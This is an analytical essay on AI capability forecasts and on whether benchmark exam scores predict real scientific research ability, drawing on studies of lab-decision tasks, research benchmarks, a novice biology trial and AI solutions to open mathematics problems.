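Sceptics who named a specific thing AI could not do have mostly been wrong. In January 2023, after ChatGPT's model got a D on his economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later. Aschenbrenner, who recounts this bet, also cites a 2022 prediction by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that even a "GPT-5000" would be unable to reason about physical interactions. GPT-4 could do this within a year. Aschenbrenner chose these examples to support his case, so they don't show how often sceptics are wrong.

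*On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a more careful sceptical argument based on scores near zero. It cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which every model from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 had scored 0% and the best scores at the time were below 5%. Scores on any hard test stay flat until models get close to its level of difficulty. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The forecast in the title is unresolved, but this evidence no longer supports it.

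Specialists also underestimated progress on problems that nobody had solved. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly from expecting a wider gap between answering questions with known answers and making new discoveries. Cotra was about 80% confident that AI would not be able to write a publishable paper in theoretical mathematics or computer science from scratch by the end of 2026. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems.

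Doubters have a better record on how soon AI would change the world outside tests. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026, and four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
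- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025

The one success was a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is an exam. Five predictions is a small sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones, which probably fail more often than most. Amodei's prediction may also have come true late, at least at his own company. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, within the delay that Todd's rule allows.

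Doubters were right about only some of AI's real-world effects. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in economic output or employment by now. But even the AI Digest's readers, who were unusually optimistic about AI, underestimated revenue. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

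Both camps also tend to be overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about how well AI would do in a programming contest by 2027, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right. If readers had judged their uncertainty well, about nine in ten would be right.

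### What a trend across many tests predicts

A single test is a poor basis for long-range forecasts because its scores stop rising near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests, can keep rising. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, extend its past trend in a straight line to get what they call a naive forecast. They describe one year's average progress as about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

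Cotra used the index for her 2026 forecast. Gemini 3 Pro held the record at 154, and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly in line with that trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, so her forecast was at least five points too low, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. After overestimating benchmark progress in 2025, she had underestimated it in 2026.

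She also converted the index into scores on particular tests. An index of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, but she expected the real score to be nearer 80% because progress slows as scores approach the top. Todd reports 94%, well above both figures, though repairs to the faulty problems probably account for part of the difference.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the record kept rising at that pace from 174, it would reach about 188 in November 2027. The score rose faster in the latest year, gaining 20 points, 12 of them after June. Ho and colleagues found in simulated data that their method could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The recent jump could be the start of such a doubling, but a single unusually strong model could also cause it,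 and adding new tests to the index can change older scores.

The forecast for 188 also gives little information about any particular exam, and the index has the faults of the tests it is based on. If developers train their models to do well on those tests, the index will rise faster than the models' usefulness.

### When Humanity's Last Exam might reach 90%

The same idea works for one exam if the scores are first put on a scale without a top or bottom. If *s* is the score as a fraction, its log-odds are

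ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 90% has log-odds of 2.20. Under the S-curve model, a steady gain in capability produces a steady gain in log-odds, so a straight line is a reasonable first guess. HLE's best score went from 8% in January 2025 to 74.2% in November 2026:

1. The log-odds rose from −2.44 to 1.06, a gain of 3.50.
2. Over 22 months, that is about 0.159 a month.
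3. Reaching 90% requires a further gain of 1.14.
4. At the same pace, that takes about seven months, until June 2027.

This date is probably too early. The 8% is for a model working alone, but Claude Fable 5.2 had tools, so part of the rise comes from a change in the test conditions. The calculation gives quite different dates for other pairs of scores:

| First score | Latest score | Gain in log-odds per month | Projected date for 90% |
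|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0% without tools, January 2025 | 74.2% with tools, November 2026 | 0.159 | June 2027 |
| 26.6% with tools, February 2025 | 74.2% with tools, November 2026 | 0.099 | Late 2027 |
| 8.0% without tools, January 2025 | 54.8% without tools, December 2026 | 0.115 | Spring 2028 |
| 25.3% without tools, August 2025 | 54.8% without tools, December 2026 | 0.080 | Early 2029 |

The last row starts with GPT-5, so it leaves out the early months, when adversarial filtering kept scores unusually low. That choice alone makes the projected date most of a year later than in the third row. The second and fourth rows are the most consistent comparisons, and in them 90% is about a year away with tools and two years away without. Each line depends on only two scores, so one strong or weak model could move the date by months.

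Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, also has a question about what the exam's top score will be on 18 December 2026. Longer-range forecasts for difficult tests can become outdated quickly. On the LEAP panel, Todd predicted a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and models came within three points of that in September 2026.

All of these projections could be wrong if HLE's answer key contains enough errors. If the highest possible score is 85%, as the makers' own audit suggests, even a model that answers every question correctly will not score 90%. Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% would then be 87% of the highest possible score. If the formula uses 0.85 in place of 1, models with tools would reach 90% of the possible score, a raw score of 76.5%, around January 2027. Models could therefore be about a year from mastering the exam or only weeks away, depending on how many answers in the key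 are wrong.

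## From answering questions to doing science

GPT-6 Astra answers 96% of GPQA Diamond's questions correctly, but in September 2026 it met only 41% of the criteria on a test in which models choose a laboratory's next experiment. AI has also solved mathematics problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Whether a high exam score shows an expert's competence seems to depend on the kind of science and the part of a scientist's job.

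A person's exam scores are reasonable evidence of competence. A chemist who can answer GPQA's chemistry questions has usually spent years in a laboratory, learning to plan experiments and to distrust results that look too good. The exam tests only a small part of what the chemist learned, but people who do well on it tend to have the other skills too. A language model learns mostly from text and practice problems, so it could have the skills the exam measures without the others.

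### What exam questions leave out

The person who writes an exam question has already done much of the scientific work by picking a problem, making sure it has one answer, supplying the necessary facts and leaving out most distractions. A researcher has to do all of this without knowing whether an answer exists.

OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), which presents 750 research tasks in biology, describes how biologists also reconcile conflicting results, work out why a test failed, design experiments and decide what to do next when the evidence is incomplete. Before writing the tasks, OpenAI surveyed practising life scientists and sorted their work into seven kinds, from analysing data to communicating results.

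Experts also need to recognise when they don't know something, but GPQA gives no credit for that. A wrong answer and a blank both score zero, so a test-taker who has no idea should guess.

### Scores on research tasks

OpenAI released FrontierScience in December 2025 to test exam and research skills. The Olympiad part has 100 short-answer questions written by former science-olympiad medallists and coaches. The Research part has 60 tasks written by working scientists, who designed each one to take a researcher at least three to five hours. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the Research part.

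Part of that gap comes from how the research tasks are marked, rather than from the difference between answering questions and doing research. Each task is marked out of ten points, and an answer needs at least seven to pass. Suppose that a model has a 54% chance of earning each of ten one-point items, independently of the others. On average it would earn more than half of the points, but it would pass only 25% of the tasks. If its chance on each item rose to 70%, it would pass 65% of them.

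The scientists also discarded or rewrote tasks on which OpenAI's internal models did well, which lowered the company's scores. GPT-5 marks the answers, and Wang, Lin and colleagues report in *FrontierScience* that its verdicts did not differ meaningfully from human ones. They still expect the Research part to have a lower noise ceiling than the Olympiad part.

GPT-5 also scored 25% on the Research part, although GPT-5.2 scored about six points higher on GPQA Diamond. Progress on exam questions might not have carried over to research, but the test could easily have missed a real improvement, because a score of 25% on 60 tasks has a margin of error of about 11 points.

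As of May 2026, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro held the record on the Research part, with 33.4%, according to Wizwand's unofficial ranking, *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*. The strongest models of late 2026 had not come out yet.

LifeSciBench gave similar results on many more tasks. In June 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of them, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5. A pass again required 70% of the available points. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks, but 28.1% of those that came with web links or files, such as figures, tables and gene sequences. It passed 14.8% of tasks that required a numerical answer. OpenAI says stricter marking may explain part of that low score, but points out that biologists often need exact results they can use directly.

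GPT-Rosalind often completed only part of a task. On 109 of the 750 tasks, it earned at least half the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time. A scientist who can spot what is missing might find such answers useful, but someone relying on the model to complete the task would not.

Models do better on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Experts review every task, and an agent gets credit only if its work passes all of the task's tests. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 63% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59%. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score.

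Because this benchmark gives no partial credit, a score of 63% is strong evidence that a model can complete a piece of research computing from start to finish. But someone else defined each task and wrote the tests that decide whether the agent succeeded. The agent also doesn't have to handle samples or wait for cells to grow.

### Whether exam scores predict research scores

The score table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, allows a rough check. Five models have scores on GPQA Diamond, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and on Terminal-Bench-Science:

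| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 97.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 83.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 87.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 73.2% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 87.8% | 21.4% |

GPQA scores are of very little use for choosing a model for research. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 have the same GPQA score, but Fable 5.1 completed many more research tasks. GPT-6 Astra answered only about three more GPQA questions than GPT-5.6 Sol but completed nearly three times as many research tasks.

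GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath scores each have a correlation of 0.66 with Terminal-Bench-Science scores. With only five models, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong about a fifth of the time. The GPQA scores also lie within 3.4 points of one another, which leaves little variation to predict from. The correlations would probably be much stronger over a wider range of scores. GPT-4, for example, scored 39% on GPQA and would probably complete few of the research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science.

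Even tests of research skills can differ in how much improvement they show. *GeneBench-Pro* contains 129 problems in biological data analysis, in which a plausible but wrong early choice changes the rest of the analysis. The paper reports that outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems, and that the makers redesigned those whose answers were not clear enough from the data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% and GPT-6 Astra 37.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the same two models' scores differ by 42 points.

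One possible reason is that agents on Terminal-Bench-Science can often tell from an error message or strange output that something has gone wrong, while a poor choice of statistical method may produce no warning. If so, models will improve faster at the parts of research where mistakes are visible.

### Choosing the next experiment

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests how well an agent chooses the next step in a research project, which is one of the hardest parts of the job to turn into an exam question. It uses 20 decisions from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics. The agent receives the evidence that the laboratory had at the time, but not what the laboratory concluded or did, and must commit to a next step. Each task has 20 to 22 criteria, which depend on the laboratory's actual decision.

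GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash met only 18.4%, though it has a higher GPQA Diamond score than any model in the table above except GPT-6 Astra. Across the five agents, the success rate was 47% on criteria about identifying what something is and 21% on those about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

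The criteria could be unfair, because another good laboratory might have made different decisions. To test whether agents could meet them, Reilly and colleagues picked five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each task. With the hints, GPT-6 Astra got all five right.

In one task, a compound had triggered a strong early signal in dying cells, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment to find out but ranked it second. With the hint "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander," GPT-6 Astra's score on the task rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. In another task, the hint corrected the main decision but raised the overall score only from 35% to 40%.

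Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't reliably use it. The hints show that the criteria were achievable, though luck may have helped, since each hinted task was run only once. But the people who wrote the hints knew what the agents had missed, so they could tell the agents which considerations mattered, and knowing that is a large part of scientific judgment.

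The hint about causes and bystanders is also good general advice. If adding such advice to every task raised scores as much, the weakness would be easy to fix. But if each piece of advice helped only on certain tasks, an expert would still have to choose which to give.

LabBench has only 20 tasks, and Reilly and colleagues give no score for human scientists, so it isn't clear how far 41% is below an expert's level. Their company, Gamow Labs, offers to produce such data for AI developers, so it has a reason to emphasise what models can't do. The difference between identifying and choosing is more informative than the overall score, because both figures come from the same agents and tasks.

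Evidence is also harder to judge before it has been cleaned up. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks on raw laboratory data. OpenAI says it made the benchmark because older tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "the last hurdle for AI scientists", the tasks came from real experiments and include photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. OpenAI created them with Ligo, an enzyme-design company.

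### Guessing and careless mistakes

AA-Omniscience measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. In October, the company had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The difference matters to anyone who relies on the answers. Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions, so both would score 50% on an ordinary exam. If one guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, it gives about 30 wrong answers, and only 63% of the answers it gives are correct. If the other guesses wrongly on only 4% of the rest, it gives two wrong answers, and 96% of the answers it gives are correct.

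This doesn't mean Gemini 4 Argon is the better scientist. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero but be useless. GPT-6.2 Astra also answers more of the test's questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice as much weight as not guessing when it adds the test to its overall index. The best balance depends on the work. A wrong guess does little harm if a researcher can check it in a minute, but it can waste weeks if it determines which experiment to run.

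Models also make mistakes on tasks they can do. On the simple prompts of Humanity's First Exam, the five best models averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time. Yet Kelly and colleagues found that, with four attempts, these models succeeded at least once on every group of prompts.

Small error rates add up in research, where one step depends on another. An agent that completes each step correctly 97% of the time, and can't notice its mistakes, will finish a 20-step analysis without an error only 54% of the time. Scientists also make mistakes, but they often catch them when a later result doesn't make sense. A test of single questions doesn't measure whether a model would catch its own.

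Kelly and colleagues chose their prompts partly because at least one of five models had failed them at least once in four tries, so the error rates are higher than they would be on typical easy tasks. Still, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with mistakes on text. Together with GPT-Rosalind's trouble with figures and files, this suggests that a model's weakest point in a laboratory may be perceiving its inputs correctly.

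### A trial with 153 novices

A more direct test is to give people an AI model and see whether they do better laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial of whether AI could help untrained people with potentially dangerous biology. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on a series of practical tasks, one group with AI models and the other with only the internet. The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks.

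By then, o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on questions tailored to their specialisms. Yet novices with constant access to a model didn't do much better, which suggests that such scores don't amount to an expert's competence. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice and a chatbot can't pass on in text.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that this was only part of the explanation. They and other researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, went back over the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with planning that people could do entirely on a computer, followed by lab work.

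The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having planned correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded at the bench, which suggested poor hands-on skills. But many of the 56 had requested several possible materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%. The AI models often gave wrong advice on the planning step, where written advice should have been enough.

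In the trial, the models' knowledge was less reliable than their exam scores suggested, especially when novices asked vague or incomplete questions. Test makers write clear questions that include everything needed to answer them, but novices often don't know what to mention. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes, so a new trial might have a different result.

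The reanalysis doesn't prove that better advice would have produced more successes. People who planned badly may also have been worse at practical work, in which case correcting their plans would have helped fewer of them than the 41% suggests. Neither the trial nor the reanalysis tested AI with experienced scientists, who could have asked better questions and rejected bad answers.

### Open problems in mathematics

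Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that high exam scores can be followed by real expertise. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an exam for high-school students. Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

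The proof was one of many recent solutions to open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

By October 2026, OpenAI had released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI also published a complete proof that a computer can check for 42% of the 372. At least three results were of the standard that wins a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

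These successes don't depend on one narrow technique. Only 78 of the 372 results disproved a general claim by counterexample, a task computers might be unusually good at because a single counterexample is enough. djbinder found about the same proportion, a fifth, among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems. The proportion was a quarter for human results over the past decade.

No answer key existed for these problems, so the models could not have learned the answers from one. The results also address the main objection to closed-ended exams, which is that experts have to solve problems whose answers nobody knows. But people still chose the problems. Mathematicians had already identified the 4,000 questions as interesting, and a proof of a famous conjecture is valuable partly because others spent decades working out why it matters.

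It can also be hard to say how much of a solution came from AI. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the results of mid-2026 an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. For its own list of unsolved problems, Epoch AI credits AI with a solution only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It withheld credit for one solution because an author said the human collaborators had made some of the most important mathematical decisions.

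### Why laboratory science may be different

Mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, so failed attempts are cheap. OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6%. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If every attempt cost $500, including the failures, one full solution would cost about $8,500. If a model proposed explanations in biology and was also right 6% of the time, but each proposal needed a $10,000 experiment, one success would cost about $170,000 in experiments.

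Experiments also give less certain results than proof checkers. A proof checker either accepts every step or shows where the argument breaks down, but an experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because of a problem with the dose, the cells or the technique. During training, a program that checks answers can reward a model for correct ones millions of times. No laboratory could provide that much feedback, especially when cells take days or weeks to respond.

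OpenAI makes a similar distinction and says AI's progress has been most visible in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. To test how a model handles real experiments, OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard laboratory procedure, analysed the results and suggested further changes. Over several rounds, it introduced a new mechanism.

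That is evidence that a model can contribute to laboratory science when it gets feedback from experiments. But the system was simple and the goal was clearly defined as making one procedure more efficient, so the experiment tested few of the decisions that LabBench is about. A model that is good at improving a number it can measure may still be poor at deciding which question deserves an experiment.

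Scores on mathematics tests aren't enough to establish how well a model can do science either. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but Fable 5.1 completed more than twice as many Terminal-Bench-Science tasks. Those tasks are done on a computer, and laboratory work differs even more from mathematics.

Mathematics could also help laboratory science indirectly. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, but he has no doubt that some of the ideas would be useful if mathematicians came to understand them. AI would then be valuable to science, though not yet a substitute for an experimental scientist.

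### What scientists report

Scientists who use AI say it already saves them time. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and almost half used it every day. OpenAI says that on some tasks, such as literature searches and complex proofs, GPT-5 has often cut days or weeks of work to hours.

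Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week. Users estimated this figure themselves and may have forgotten the time they spent checking answers, and both studies come from companies that sell AI. Even so, scientists probably wouldn't use a useless tool every day. The time saved is evidence that models can do parts of a scientist's job, but it doesn't show that they are as competent as a scientist.

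In the same survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. When a laboratory has more ideas than it can test, choosing which experiment to run first matters more, and no agent on LabBench could reliably make that choice without a hint.
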